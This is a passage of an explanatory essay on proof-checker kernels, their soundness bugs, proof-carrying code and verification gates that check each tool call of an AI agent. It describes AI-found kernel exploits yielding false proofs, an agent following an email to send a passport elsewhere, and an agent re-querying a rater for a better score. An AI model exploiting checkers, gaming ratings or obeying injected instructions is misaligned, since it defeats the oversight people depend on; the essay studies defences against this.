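The kernels of Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) must also check definitions of data types such as `num` above, and decide whether two expressions compute to the same result. This lets proofs leave out calculations that the kernel can repeat. But the extra tasks need extra code, and some of the errors found in Lean in 2026 were in that code.

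### What lies outside the kernel

A perfect kernel does not help if the user has stated the wrong theorem. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), a report on a large mathematical collaboration that used Lean, notes that Lean cannot protect users from false statements they write. Lawrence Paulson, the creator of Isabelle, wrote in a mailing-list discussion with Schmalz and others, "I have never seen a piece of work spoilt by soundness bugs", though he had seen plenty spoilt by unrealistic models, wrong axioms and proofs of irrelevant properties.

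Users can also add axioms, including false ones, so *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) requires a list of the axioms behind each proof as well as the kernel's approval.

Some commands bring in an axiom without the user writing one. Lean's `native_decide` settles a question by compiling and running a program, then uses an axiom to accept the answer. According to *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), this extends the trusted base beyond the kernel to include the entire compiler, and known compiler bugs have produced proofs of a contradiction this way.

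The tools around a kernel can also report success when the kernel has not approved a proof. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* describes a search command in versions of Lean before 4.20.0 that could do this without the usual warning about missing steps. *NanoProof* (2026) found a similar fault in the Lean REPL, a tool through which other programs send Lean one proof step at a time. The REPL didn't have the kernel check each step, so it sometimes accepted incorrect proofs. Its developers added the check, but the new version rejected some correct proofs that split into several cases. NanoProof's prover now sends every finished proof directly to Lean.

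Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows how convincing such a failure can look. The company's researchers made Lean 4.33.1 display blue check marks beside a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The fault was in a function that extracts pieces of text, not in the kernel. They found the fault while testing a new code review method with GPT-5.6.

Below the kernel are the compiler, the software that runs the compiled program, and the hardware. An article that bumbledraven (2026) shared under the title *Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug* describes two faults in a program verified with Lean. One let an attacker make the program unavailable, which the specification had not ruled out. The other was a memory error in the C++ code that runs Lean programs. Harrison worries less about hardware. Particles can flip bits in a chip,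 but engineers of high-integrity systems have well-established ways of dealing with this.

### Errors in real kernels

Early versions of HOL, the family of provers to which HOL Light belongs, had errors in both the logic and the code. One flaw in the logic let a definition refer to an unspecified type even if the name being defined did not. For example, we could define c as "type A has only one element". Then c is true if we choose a type with one element for A, but false if we choose the type of truth values, which has two, so the prover could derive a contradiction.

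Harrison found that almost all the coding errors in HOL systems involved renaming variables. For example, a function might ignore its input x and return another variable, also called x, of a different type. The prover tells the two variables apart by their types. If it later makes the types equal without renaming one of the variables, the function returns its own input, and a theorem about the original function silently becomes a claim about a different one.

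These errors seem to have done little damage. Carneiro (2016), in *Talk on Formal Verification*, quotes Paulson as saying that he knew of no published machine proof of a theorem that turned out to be false. Harrison mentions one near miss, in which people announced that a prover had solved an open problem and then traced the result to a bug in the prover.

In July 2026 the developers of Lean fixed two kernel errors within a week. Patrick Hulin found the first with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the 22 July release notes (Lean, 2026), an attacker could use it to prove anything, but only by running a hostile program in the same process as the kernel. Such a program already had simpler ways to get a bad proof accepted. The error did not affect people who checked suspicious proofs with comparator, a separate tool that restricts which axioms a proof may use.

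Three days later, a repository appeared with a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance. The conjecture is that if we start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, we eventually reach 1. The proof had no missing steps and Lean accepted it, but it exploited an error in how the kernel checked a complicated kind of data type. According to the developers' account, quoted in Tildes' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it on 28 July, and the developers published a fix within an hour. This error was more serious than Hulin's because it also got past comparator.

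Lean 4.34.0 fixed three more soundness errors. Kang and Kim report that OpenAI had found them by using AI to attack the kernel, and that one of its agents had used one of the errors to construct two different proofs of a contradiction. The kernel still had errors that a determined search could find, even after years of ordinary use had made it look dependable. These errors may have been there for a long time, so the burst of discoveries doesn't show that the kernel had become less reliable.

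### What a second checker adds

One precaution is to require two checkers to accept the same proof. *The Equational Theories Project* recommends that the second be an independent implementation, so that it can also catch mistakes in the first. Lean has at least two such alternatives, nanoda and Lean4Lean. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents the latter as the first complete alternative to Lean's own checker. It can check all of Mathlib but runs 20% to 50% slower than Lean's own.

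If two checkers each wrongly accept one false proof in a thousand, and their errors are unrelated, both should accept the same false proof only about once in a million. This estimate holds for accidental errors but not for a suggester that searches for a proof both will accept, because the suggester needs only one error in each checker and a way to trigger both with the same file.

The Collatz disproof passed both Lean and nanoda by exploiting a different error in each. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* describes nanoda's acceptance of the proof as puzzling, but the 28 July release notes of Lean (2026) explain that nanoda had an error unrelated to Lean's. Someone had independently reported the nanoda error, and its fix was very recent, so users needed to update both programs.

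Independent programs can also share an error. In another case, Lean's kernel accepted a proof of a contradiction because it failed to reject a malformed expression. Lean's developers found that nanoda accepted the proof too, though they believe Lean4Lean would have rejected it. A second checker is still worth having, because Lean's developers note that some kernel errors get past comparator unless users also run a checker such as nanoda. Adding checkers to a suggester-verifier agent is fairly easy, since the agent can treat any disagreement as a failed proof and take the fallback action.

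How independent a second checker is depends on what it runs on. In another Isabelle discussion, Makarius, one of the system's main developers, asked for a separately written and maintained checker that runs on a different language implementation from Isabelle's. Paulson suggested also writing proofs that a mathematician can read without any software. That would help with an important theorem, but a mathematician could not keep up with an agent that makes a decision every half second.

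### Checkers that people have verified

Programmers can also prove that a checker is correct. Harrison did much of this for HOL Light in 2006, using HOL Light itself. Gödel's theorem prevents a consistent prover of this kind from proving its own consistency, so he proved two related results. He first added an axiom about large sets to HOL Light and used it to prove that HOL is consistent. He then proved, without the added axiom, that HOL is consistent if its axiom of infinity, which provides an infinite type, is removed.

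The extra axiom is necessary because this kind of consistency proof needs a set to represent every type. Without the axiom of infinity, the basic types can have one and two elements, and every type built from them is finite, so a single infinite set is large enough to hold them all. With the axiom of infinity, the smallest infinite type is as large as the set of whole numbers, the type of its subsets is larger, and taking subsets again always gives a larger type. HOL cannot prove that any one set is large enough to hold all of these types, so Harrison's axiom supplies such a set. The axiom is not controversial, since ordinary set theory proves that sets of this size exist.

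Harrison used HOL Light to verify itself, so an error in it could have let a wrong proof through. He replies that such an error would have to appear in this proof after nobody had noticed it anywhere else. HOL Light can also export its proofs to Isabelle, which works quite differently inside. He argues that even the result without the axiom of infinity is useful, because the renaming errors would have caused a contradiction with or without that axiom. His proof did not cover the rules for definitions, and it was about a mathematical model of the code that simplified some of OCaml's features.

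In *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, Kumar, Arthan and colleagues closed both gaps. They included definitions and produced a version of the kernel in CakeML, an ML-like language whose behaviour has an exact mathematical description. They proved that a kernel function that starts from valid theorems finishes and returns only valid ones. They stated the required facts about sets as assumptions of their theorems rather than adding an axiom to the prover, so readers can see which results depend on an infinite set. They planned to compile the kernel with CakeML's verified compiler, which would also remove the compiler from the trusted base. *A Mechanised Semantics for HOL with Ad-hoc Overloading*, by Åman Pohjola and Gengelbach, calls this formalisation Candle and extends it to a version of HOL in which one name can have different definitions for different types.

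The MetaRocq project has verified a checker for Rocq, written in Rocq. The proof assumes that every calculation with a well-typed expression eventually ends. This assumption would imply that Rocq is consistent, so Rocq cannot prove it.

Similarly, Carneiro wrote Lean4Lean in Lean so that people could eventually prove things about it, but in 2024 he reported only first steps towards a proof. More has been proved about Lean's logic than about its code. *Bennett's Conjecture in Lean 4* (2026) cites Carneiro's earlier result that the logic is consistent if set theory with certain very large infinite sets is consistent. That result does not rule out programming errors, such as the one the Collatz disproof exploited.

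### From "provable" to "true" inside a prover

Even with a sound checker, an agent must infer that a statement is true from the fact that it is provable before it can approve a successor. In 2015, Fallenstein and Kumar built software for a version of this inference, using the theorem prover HOL4 and an earlier form of Kumar and colleagues' soundness proof.

Their construction uses two copies of the logic. Outer HOL is the logic in which HOL4 proves theorems. Inner HOL is a mathematical description of the same logic that outer HOL can reason about. The software takes a sentence φ and produces an outer theorem saying that if inner HOL proves φ, then φ is true. The argument has two steps:

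1. The soundness proof shows that anything inner HOL proves is true in every model of inner HOL. A model is a collection of sets that gives each symbol a meaning.
2. The software builds one model in which the symbols of φ mean the same as they do in outer HOL. If φ is true in that model, it is true outside as well.

For 0 = 1, this amounts to a proof that inner HOL is consistent, so outer HOL needs an extra assumption. Fallenstein and Kumar assume there is a strongly inaccessible cardinal, an infinite size so large that it can't be reached from smaller sizes by forming sets of subsets or by combining fewer than that many smaller sets. This assumption is stronger than necessary, and much stronger than Harrison's axiom, but set theorists have long studied it.

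The software that does this is about 1,800 lines of ML, with another 1,000 lines of proof. Because HOL4 follows the LCF design, a mistake in those lines could make the software fail but could not produce a false theorem. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the most important difficulty came from HOL's polymorphism, which lets one definition apply to many types at once. The theory had given little hint of this difficulty.

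The basic method works only once. A proof in inner HOL cannot use the assumption about an inaccessible cardinal, so an updated system could not approve another update in the same way. Fallenstein and Kumar therefore assume a series of such cardinals, each larger than the one before. To show, for example, that a system stays safe through three updates, they would assume three cardinals and use the largest to justify trusting the proof that came with the first update. That proof may assume the other two, which are just enough to cover the two remaining updates.

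Each update therefore uses up one cardinal but also leaves one fewer update to cover. This lets every version require the same proof about the next: that, for every number t, t nested cardinals are enough to show it safe through t updates. This requirement doesn't weaken from one version to the next, as the theories did in the countdown from T₇. The designers still have to assume from outside that nested series of every finite length exist. Fallenstein and Kumar show that this holds in set theory with a Mahlo cardinal, a still larger kind of infinity.

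Fallenstein and Kumar also suggest using their method to replace a proof checker. Milawa, the prover that Davis and Myreen verified down to its machine code, can install a new checker given a proof that the new one accepts only statements the old one could have proved. With Fallenstein and Kumar's method, a prover could instead require a proof that whatever the new checker accepts is true. The new checker could then prove things the old one could not, but they left comparing the two rules to later work.

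## How does proof-carrying code work, and can AI agents be run that way?

Proof-carrying code is a program that arrives with a formal proof that it is safe to run. The receiving computer checks the proof once and then runs the program at full speed, no matter who wrote it. George Necula and Peter Lee demonstrated this for short programs in 1996. In 2026, several groups applied similar ideas to AI agents, mostly by checking each action before the agent takes it. These systems' guarantees can hold even for a malicious agent, but only if people have described the agent's tools and limits correctly.

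### Running a stranger's code inside an operating system

The core of an operating system can read and overwrite any part of a computer's memory. Programmers call it a kernel too, but it has nothing to do with the kernel of a theorem prover. An application can gain a lot of speed by running some of its own code there, but a bug in that code could crash the whole machine. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, described how an operating system could accept such code from anyone:

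1. The designers of the operating system publish a safety policy. It contains a procedure that turns any program into a logical condition, the axioms that a proof may use, and a precondition, which states what will be true whenever the system starts the program.
2. The producer of the code uses the procedure to work out the condition for the program, and then proves it.
3. The operating system receives the program and the proof. It works out the condition again from the program it received, and checks that the proof establishes this condition.
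4. If the check succeeds, the system runs the program as often as it likes, without checking anything while it runs.

Because of the third step, nobody can get an unsafe program accepted by attaching a valid proof for a different program. If someone changes the program in transit, the condition usually changes too, and the proof no longer matches it. If the proof still matches, the changed program is also safe. A digital signature would only show where the program came from, and a trusted company can sign a faulty program.

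In proof-carrying code, the producer acts as the suggester, and the fallback is to refuse the program. But the proof covers every future run, so the program needs to be checked only once, while a suggester-verifier agent needs a check for every decision.

### From a program to a condition

Necula and Lee give a small example. An operating system keeps a table in which each entry has two parts, a tag and some data. A user's program may read both parts of its own entry, but it may change the data only if the tag is not 0. When the program starts, r0 holds the address of the tag, and the data is 8 bytes further on. The names r0, r1 and r2 stand for registers, the processor's own storage slots. In simplified notation, this program adds 1 to the data if the tag allows it:

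```
1  r1 := r0 + 8            address of the data
2  r0 := memory[r0 + 8]    the data
3  r2 := memory[r1 - 8]    the tag
4  r0 := r0 + 1
5  if r2 = 0, go to line 7
6  memory[r1] := r0
7  return
```

The procedure starts at the end and works backwards. At each line, it finds what must be true for the rest of the program to be safe:

- Before line 7, nothing.
- Before line 6, the address r1 must be writable.
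- Before line 5, r1 must be writable if r2 is not 0.
- Before line 4, the same, because line 4 changes only r0.
- Before line 3, r1 − 8 must be readable, and r1 must be writable if the value stored at r1 − 8 is not 0.
- Before line 2, r0 + 8 must be readable as well.
- Before line 1, the same again, with r0 + 8 in place of r1.

So the final condition is that r0 + 8 and r0 + 8 − 8 are readable, and that r0 + 8 is writable if the value at r0 + 8 − 8 is not 0. The precondition already guarantees this with r0 in place of r0 + 8 − 8, so the proof only has to show that r0 + 8 − 8 equals r0, which holds for any valid register value. The system checked this proof in 1.4 milliseconds.

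Suppose a malicious producer deletes line 5, so that the program always changes the data. The condition now requires r0 + 8 to be writable whatever the tag is. That doesn't follow from the precondition, so if the axioms are sound, the producer cannot prove it.

Working backwards through a loop would never end, so the producer has to supply a loop invariant, a statement that is true at the start of every round. *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) does this for a program that adds up the numbers in a list. The invariant is that one register holds a list and another holds a whole number. The condition then requires that the invariant is true when the loop begins, and that each round keeps it true and leaves a whole number as the result when the loop ends. Proving the condition shows that the program handles its data correctly, but not that it gets the right sum.

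### The packet-filter experiment

A packet filter is a short program that looks at each packet of data arriving from a network and decides whether an application wants it. Necula and Lee wrote four of them by hand in the machine-level language of a 175 MHz computer. Their policy let a filter read the packet and 16 bytes of working memory, and write only to the working memory. It also allowed jumps only forwards, which guarantees that a filter finishes. IP, ARP and TCP in this table are standard formats for network traffic:

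| What the filter accepts | Instructions | Size with proof | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| All IP packets | 8 | 385 bytes | 0.78 ms |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 bytes | 1.07 ms |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 bytes | 2.35 ms |
| TCP packets for one destination port | 28 | 814 bytes | 1.71 ms |

The proofs were about three times as large as the code. Finding one took 5 to 10 seconds, thousands of times longer than checking it, and sometimes the programmer had to add a new fact about arithmetic to the prover.

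Necula and Lee then ran the filters on 200,000 recorded packets. The filters with proofs were about ten times faster than the usual method at the time, an interpreter that checked every memory access as the filter ran. They were about 25% faster than filters that used software fault isolation, which inserts checks into the machine code. They were also faster than filters written in Modula-3, a programming language that prevents unsafe memory access. The comparison with fault isolation is the fairest, because both versions used the same hand-written code, while a compiler produced the Modula-3 version.

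Checking the proof takes time at the start, which the faster filter makes up for as it processes packets. For the last filter in the table, this took 1,200 packets compared with the interpreter, 10,500 compared with Modula-3 and 28,000 compared with fault isolation. The researchers' network carried about 1,000 packets a second, so even 28,000 packets would take only about 28 seconds.

These programs are tiny, and none of the filters has a loop. Necula and Lee also certified a 39-instruction routine that uses a loop to compute a checksum for detecting transmission errors. It ran twice as fast as the operating system's own version, and its proof took 3.6 milliseconds to check. But their prover could not find loop invariants, so they wrote the invariant by hand. They considered this limitation the main obstacle to certifying larger programs automatically. Proofs can also grow exponentially with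 the length of a program, though this did not happen in their examples.

If a producer finds it hard to prove that an address lies inside the packet, they can add an instruction that stops the program when it doesn't. This makes the proof easy but slows the program slightly. Similarly, if an agent's suggester cannot prove that the tank will stay below 90 litres, it could propose "carry on, but stop if the tank passes 90 litres".

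Linux, by contrast, accepts programs in a format called eBPF without any proof, and a verifier inside the operating system analyses each one. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rax* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2025) describes how this verifier rejects some safe programs because its analysis does not match what developers expect. The verifier grew from about 7,300 lines of code in 2019 to about 17,900 in 2023. Necula and Lee's proof checker took about five pages because the producer did all the difficult reasoning, but their approach requires somebody to produce the proofs.

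### Foundational proof-carrying code

Besides those five pages, the trusted base includes the procedure that works out the condition. If that procedure left out the requirement that line 6 have a writable address, the program without line 5 would pass with a valid proof. *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* (Appel, 2001) reports that this procedure alone took 23,000 lines of code in one later system.

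To fix this, Appel drops the procedure and describes the processor itself in logic. For each instruction, a formula relates the state before it to the state after it. For example, an instruction that adds two registers puts their sum in a third register and leaves everything else unchanged. The formula for reading memory also requires that the program be allowed to read the address. If it isn't, the formula allows no next state. A program is safe if it can never reach a state that has no next state.

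The producer has to prove exactly that statement about the program. The producer may still reason backwards or use rules about data types, but must prove in the logic that these methods are correct. This makes the proofs harder to write, but it lets a producer invent a new method and use it at once, without asking the host to trust it.

*A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (Appel, Michael and colleagues, 2003) presents such a system, built with a trusted base of under 2,700 lines. A conventional proof-carrying system for Java needed 36,000, and ordinary Java systems needed 50,000 to 200,000. According to the paper, early web browsers with Java had about one security bug per 3,000 lines. At that rate, 36,000 lines would contain twelve bugs and 2,700 lines about one, although the rate for a formal description of a processor could be quite different.

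More than two thirds of the small trusted base is specification: 1,465 lines describe the processor's instructions, 105 define safety, and 295 cover the logic and arithmetic. The checker and everything else take up the remaining 835 or so. The processor has an official manual, and the definition of safety covers only illegal instructions and memory access, whereas the specification for an agent that books hotels has to describe hotels.

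### One proof for each tool call

Unlike a packet filter, a language-model agent cannot be certified before it runs. Its next action depends on billions of numbers in a neural network, and nobody knows how to turn these into a condition that could be proved. But the agent can affect the world only through its tools, and a gate can check each tool call separately, with the language model acting as the suggester.

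Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, work this out for agents that act on behalf of people who may not trust each other. In their example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to book three nights and obtain a visa. The contract has three constraints that must hold at all times:

- The agent commits at most 2,000 EUR.
- The passport goes only to the consulate.
- The agent books only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

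The agent runs inside a program called the Airlock, which controls all the tools and holds the passport and the agency's 300 EUR fee. The agent must attach a proof to every tool call. If the proof fails, the call doesn't run, and the agent can try again or do something else.

The agent in the example first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating, so the agent cannot prove that the booking is allowed. It asks a language model that both parties chose in advance for a rating, and gets a 5. It asks again and gets the same 5, because the Airlock has recorded the first answer. Without that record, the agent could keep asking until a rating reached 7.

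Later, the agent reads an email asking it to send the passport to a different address, and tries to do so. The Airlock blocks the call because the address isn't the consulate's. It does not have to recognise the email as an attack, or find out whether the agent was fooled or dishonest. Once the agent has booked all three nights and the consulate has granted the visa, the agent proves both facts and the Airlock pays the agency.

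### What the agent has to prove

The Airlock itself writes the statement that the agent must prove, as the host does in proof-carrying code. It uses a model of the tool, which lists what could happen during a call. Write C for the constraints, and D(s, s′) for "a call that starts in state s could pass through or end in state s′". The agent sees only part of the state, so it has to prove the following for every state s that fits what it sees and satisfies C:

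- There is at least one s′ with D(s, s′).
- Every s′ with D(s, s′) satisfies C.

Suppose the agent has already committed 1,300 EUR, and a payment tool may add a fee of up to 30 EUR. A payment of 660 EUR passes, because the total will be at most 1,990 EUR. A payment of 680 EUR does not, because the total could reach 2,010 EUR. The first line of the statement rules out calls for which the model lists no outcomes. Without it, "every outcome satisfies C" would be true of such a call because there would be no outcome to violate C, and the agent could make the call without anyone knowing what it might do.

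The situation can change while the agent looks for a proof. During the search, the Airlock repeatedly runs a short control routine, and the agent can prove that its call will still be acceptable after a certain number of these rounds. For example, suppose the cost of a booking can rise by at most 2 EUR a round and stays fixed during the call. If the budget has 10 EUR to spare, the proof can allow for five rounds. After the sixth, the Airlock will no longer accept the proof.

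The control routine is also the fallback. It normally waits, but it can correct a problem or end the contract and refund the fee, for instance shortly before the deadline.

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the constraints hold at every moment from the start of the contract until it closes, including in the middle of a tool call. The theorem has four assumptions:

- The proof checker accepts only true statements.
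- Each tool's model includes everything that can really happen during a call.
- The control routine starts the contract only in a state that satisfies the constraints, and never breaks them afterwards.
- The Airlock works as specified and runs only the calls that it has checked.

The proof is an induction like the one for the Simplex architecture. It depends on the third assumption, which requires the fallback to keep the system within the constraints from any state that satisfies them. None of the four assumptions is about the agent, so the theorem holds for a hostile agent as well as a careless one. But the Airlock has to ensure that the agent has no other way to reach the outside world.

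The second assumption looks the hardest to justify. If a hotel can add a tourist tax that the model leaves out, the family may owe more than 2,000 EUR even though every proof was valid. The theorem also covers only the conditions in the contract. It guarantees that every hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7, but the family may still dislike one.

Ciliberto and colleagues contrast the Airlock with a policy engine, a program that decides by itself whether to allow an action. A policy engine can enforce only rules it can evaluate on the spot, so it has the same weakness as the Linux verifier. The Airlock can enforce any constraint that the contract's language can express, as long as the agent finds the proofs. But the travel example is an illustration with simplified proofs, and it gives little evidence of how often real agents would find the proofs they need.

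### Tools that cannot exceed their permissions

An agent may also make new tools. An agent that often searches a folder for unfinished tasks, for example, can save effort by writing a program to do it. But the new program might do something the agent isn't allowed to do. L3M, a system by Eisenach and colleagues, deals with this by using types, the labels a programming language attaches to programs and data.

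When an agent starts, L3M creates a token for each permission the agent has, such as access to one folder or to the network. Every operation that touches files, the network or other programs needs the matching token as an input. The agent writes its tools in Lean, which is a programming language as well as a theorem prover. In simplified notation, two tools might have these types:

```
listUnfinished  : ReadToken → Folder → TaskList
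emailUnfinished : ReadToken → NetworkToken → Folder → Result
```

The first tool cannot send anything over the network, whatever its code does, because it never receives a network token and cannot make one. A person can see this from the tool's type without reading the program. The type takes the place of the safety proof. Lean's type checker and a check on which building blocks the program uses together take the place of the verifier. This resembles LCF, where only the kernel can make theorems.

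Eisenach and colleagues prove several properties of the code that performs these checks, and list what each proof leaves open:

| Guarantee | What the proof leaves open |
|---|---|
| A file tool cannot name a path outside the agent's folders | It covers only the text of the path. L3M checks separately for links that lead elsewhere |
| A new agent starts with no more authority than its parent, and no agent can give itself more | It covers the records that agents can write, but not permissions that people grant later |
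| L3M creates a token only for a permission the agent has | The software that builds L3M prevents forged tokens, without a proof |
| An agent and all its descendants together cannot exceed its budget | It covers one round of lending. Later loans and repayments need a further proof |
| A new tool uses only approved building blocks | It covers only those the program names directly, and trusts the code behind them |
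| By default, an action always gets a review if L3M cannot undo it and no token limits it | Nothing beyond Lean's kernel |
| Undoing a recorded edit restores the same bytes | The storage must return what it saved |

These theorems are about authority, and an agent can do harm within its authority. An agent allowed to read customer records and use the network could publish the records. L3M therefore also tries to keep such permissions apart. For example, when a program runs in a container with access to private files, neither that step nor any later step of the same plan gets network access.

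Eisenach and colleagues also compared L3M with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents. They wanted to know how much an agent can do with tools that need no review, how useful the tools it writes are, and how much overhead review adds. These questions concern performance, not whether the limits would stop an attack.

### Is an action safe if it is consistent with the rules?

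*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework called Executable Proof-Constrained Actions, in which the agent has to express its intended action as logical formulas but doesn't have to supply a proof. An SMT solver then checks the formulas against a fixed set of safety axioms. Such a solver searches for values that make a set of formulas true. It returns "satisfiable" if it finds some and "unsatisfiable" if it can show that none exist, and sometimes it stops without an answer.

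How much the answer is worth depends on the question. Take the payment of 680 EUR again, with 1,300 EUR already committed, a limit of 2,000 EUR and an unknown fee of up to 30 EUR. There are two questions to put to the solver:

- Can the payment happen without breaking the limit? Yes, for instance with a fee of 10 EUR.
- Can the payment happen and break the limit? Yes, for instance with a fee of 25 EUR.

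Showing that an action is consistent with the safety axioms is weaker than proving it safe. The first question tests only for consistency, so a gate that relied on it would let the payment through. Only a "no" to the second question would prove the payment safe, and a gate that required that answer would block it.

Wu and colleagues describe their method in both ways. They say that the system blocks an action when it contradicts the safety axioms, which suggests the first question. They also say that an "unsatisfiable" answer guarantees that no behaviour violates the axioms, which fits only the second. In their mathematical model, each action has exactly one result in a given state. If the system also knows the whole state, the two questions are equivalent, because the single result either complies or doesn't. If information is hidden or results are uncertain, the gate has to answer the second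 question.

The guardrail paper assumes that the agent may be hostile and may know all the rules, but cannot bypass the gate, alter the axioms or tamper with the solver. The solver's verdict must also be correct, and a solver usually contains far more code than a proof kernel. Wu and colleagues criticise proof-carrying code because a proof written by a language model might not match what the system then executes. Such a mismatch would be serious, but Necula and Lee had already prevented it by making the host derive the condition to be proved from the code it is about to run.

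In tests with money transfers, no attack succeeded and the system blocked no legitimate transfer. The core calculation took 0.44 milliseconds on average. One type of attack split a forbidden transfer into smaller ones, which a gate can stop by keeping a running total. With a limit of 10,000 EUR, six transfers of 1,500 EUR pass, and the seventh fails because it would bring the total to 10,500. In a second scenario, an agent tried for twelve rounds to get data out of a simulated company and failed. These are good results, but two scenarios cannot show much about attacks the researchers didn't think of.

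Wu and colleagues describe a blocked action as a "logical paradox" and suggest that the theorems of Gödel and Turing could be a foundation for such systems. The running-total check doesn't need those theorems. It blocks the seventh transfer because that transfer would bring the total to 10,500, which is over the limit of 10,000.

### A gate that can change its own rules

In the systems described so far, the agent does not propose changes to the gate's rules. Amin's invited paper for LICS 2026, a conference on logic in computer science, uses the interpreter described earlier to explore what happens if a system can propose such changes.

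To evaluate a list such as (+ 1 2), the interpreter calls a component that applies the first item to the others. This component fails on (2 3 4) because 2 is a number, not an operation. Amin's first proposal replaces it with a component that multiplies all the numbers if the first item is a number, and otherwise passes the list to the original component. So (2 3 4) now gives 24, and (+ 1 2) still gives 3.

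The policy requires every change to be a conservative extension, which means that wherever the old component gave a result, the new one must give the same result. The proof has two cases:

1. The first item is a number. The old component would have failed, so there is no result to preserve.
2. The first item is something else. The new component calls the old one, so the results agree.

The proof has the same shape as the one for the suggester-verifier agent, with the old component as the fallback.

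The second proposal would double every numerical result. If the system installed it on top of the first, (2 3 4) would give 48 and (+ 1 2) would give 6. Because (+ 1 2) originally gave 3, the change isn't a conservative extension, and nobody can prove that it is. The gate therefore rejects it and leaves the multiplication rule in place.

Amin has published a simplified version of the software on GitHub as *namin/lean-emerald*. It has about 3,600 lines instead of 19,000. Its gate holds a list of approved changes whose proofs Lean has already checked, and refuses everything else. If the list is empty, it refuses the multiplication rule too. The software includes a proof that if a program without side effects gave a result before a series of approved changes, it gives the same result afterward.

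This preserves a program's results but not its errors. A program that used to stop with an error at (2 3 4) now continues with the value 24, which could be dangerous if someone relied on the error to stop it.

The interpreter is a program, so a second interpreter can run it, a third can run the second, and so on. This tower of interpreters has no top, and the software creates new levels only when it needs them. A change to how the user's program runs has to pass the gate between levels 0 and 1. That gate's policy is data at level 1, so the system can change it, but only through the gate between levels 1 and 2, which has its own policy.

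If someone proposes replacing the level 1 policy with "accept everything", the level 2 policy has to rule this out, or the doubling rule could get in afterwards. The same problem arises for the level 2 policy. The tower therefore lets the system change its rules, but someone still has to choose a policy at each level that protects the one below.

Amin lists the proof theory of such repeated reflection among her open questions, so she doesn't claim that the tower solves the Löbian obstacle. The tower avoids the hardest case because Lean's independent proof kernel checks the evidence for every change. The system can change what a proposal has to prove, but the program that checks the proofs stays the same.

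## What have language-model provers shown about strong search and simple checking?

Language models can now find formal proofs for almost every problem in the standard competition tests. In early 2025, even good systems solved fewer than one in ten problems on one of the harder tests. Both then and now, a proof counted only if the kernel of a theorem prover accepted it, so nobody had to trust the models. This is good evidence for the suggester-verifier idea that search can become much stronger while checking stays simple. But a proof establishes only the exact statement given to the prover, which is sometimes not what people meant.

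### A model, a checker and an error message

People and models usually write Lean proofs as a series of tactics, which are commands that each change what remains to prove. Suppose we want a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even, where "m is even" means that m = a + a for some a. A language model might send Lean this:

```
theorem sum_even (m n : Nat) (hm : Even m) (hn : Even n) : Even (m + n) := by
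  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a, by omega⟩
```

The first line is the statement. The next two lines give the names a and b to the halves of m and n. The last line offers a as half of m + n and calls `omega`, a tactic for whole-number arithmetic, to check this. The check fails because half of m + n is a + b. Lean reports the error, and the software around the model adds the report to the next prompt. If the model then changes the last line to `exact ⟨a + b, by omega⟩`, Lean accepts the proof.

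Some systems, like this one, write a whole proof at once. Others propose one tactic at a time and look at the new goal after each. Either way, a bad suggestion only wastes time.

Lean's verdicts can also be used to train the model. The simplest method rewards the model only when Lean accepts a proof, so a long proof with one bad step scores no better than nonsense. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) adds a reward for each tactic. If a proof has five tactics and the third is the first to fail, the first two score better than the last three, since everything after the failure builds on it. Training with both kinds of reward raised one model's score on miniF2F, a set of mostly school-level competition problems, from 56.7% to 59.2%. Its score on ProofNet, a set of university-level problems, hardly changed (19.1% before and 19.0% after).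 The model had 64 attempts at each problem in both tests.

### AlphaProof

The best-known system of this kind is AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind entered in the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. A neural network with 3 billion parameters reads the current state of a Lean proof and returns a list of promising tactics and an estimate of how many steps remain. A search program tries the tactics in Lean and spends most of its time on the branches that look closest to a finished proof. If a tactic splits the goal into two parts that need 3 and 7 more steps, the network should estimate 7, the length of the longer part, rather than their sum, 10.

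Training had three stages:

1. The network learned to predict the next word or symbol in about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text.
2. It learned to imitate about 300,000 individual steps from human proofs in Mathlib.
3. It practised on new problems and learned from its own successful proofs.

The third stage needed far more Lean problems than people had written, so Hubert and colleagues used a language model to turn about 1 million ordinary problems into about 80 million Lean statements. Mistranslations did little harm because AlphaProof was practicing by trying to prove some statements and disprove others, and a proof about a mistranslated problem is just as good for practice. This stage used about 80,000 TPU days, equivalent to running 4,000 of Google's AI chips for 20 days.

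For the hardest problems, AlphaProof generated simpler or more general variants of the problem, trained on them, and then returned to the original. Increasing ordinary search from 2 TPU minutes to 12 TPU hours per problem had raised the share of past IMO problems it solved by over 10 percentage points. Training on variants added another 15 points but could take hundreds of TPU days per problem.

At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems. According to the 2026 university lecture *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, only 5 of 609 human contestants solved the hardest of the three. A second system solved the geometry problem, and together the two systems reached a silver-medal score after several days of computing.

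### Goedel-Prover-V2

Goedel-Prover-V2 (2025) is a prover that anyone can download. According to *Gödel's Poetry* (Davis, 2025), its developers generated practice problems of increasing difficulty and trained the model to revise its proofs in response to Lean's error messages. They also averaged several versions of the model, because training tends to make a model's attempts too similar.

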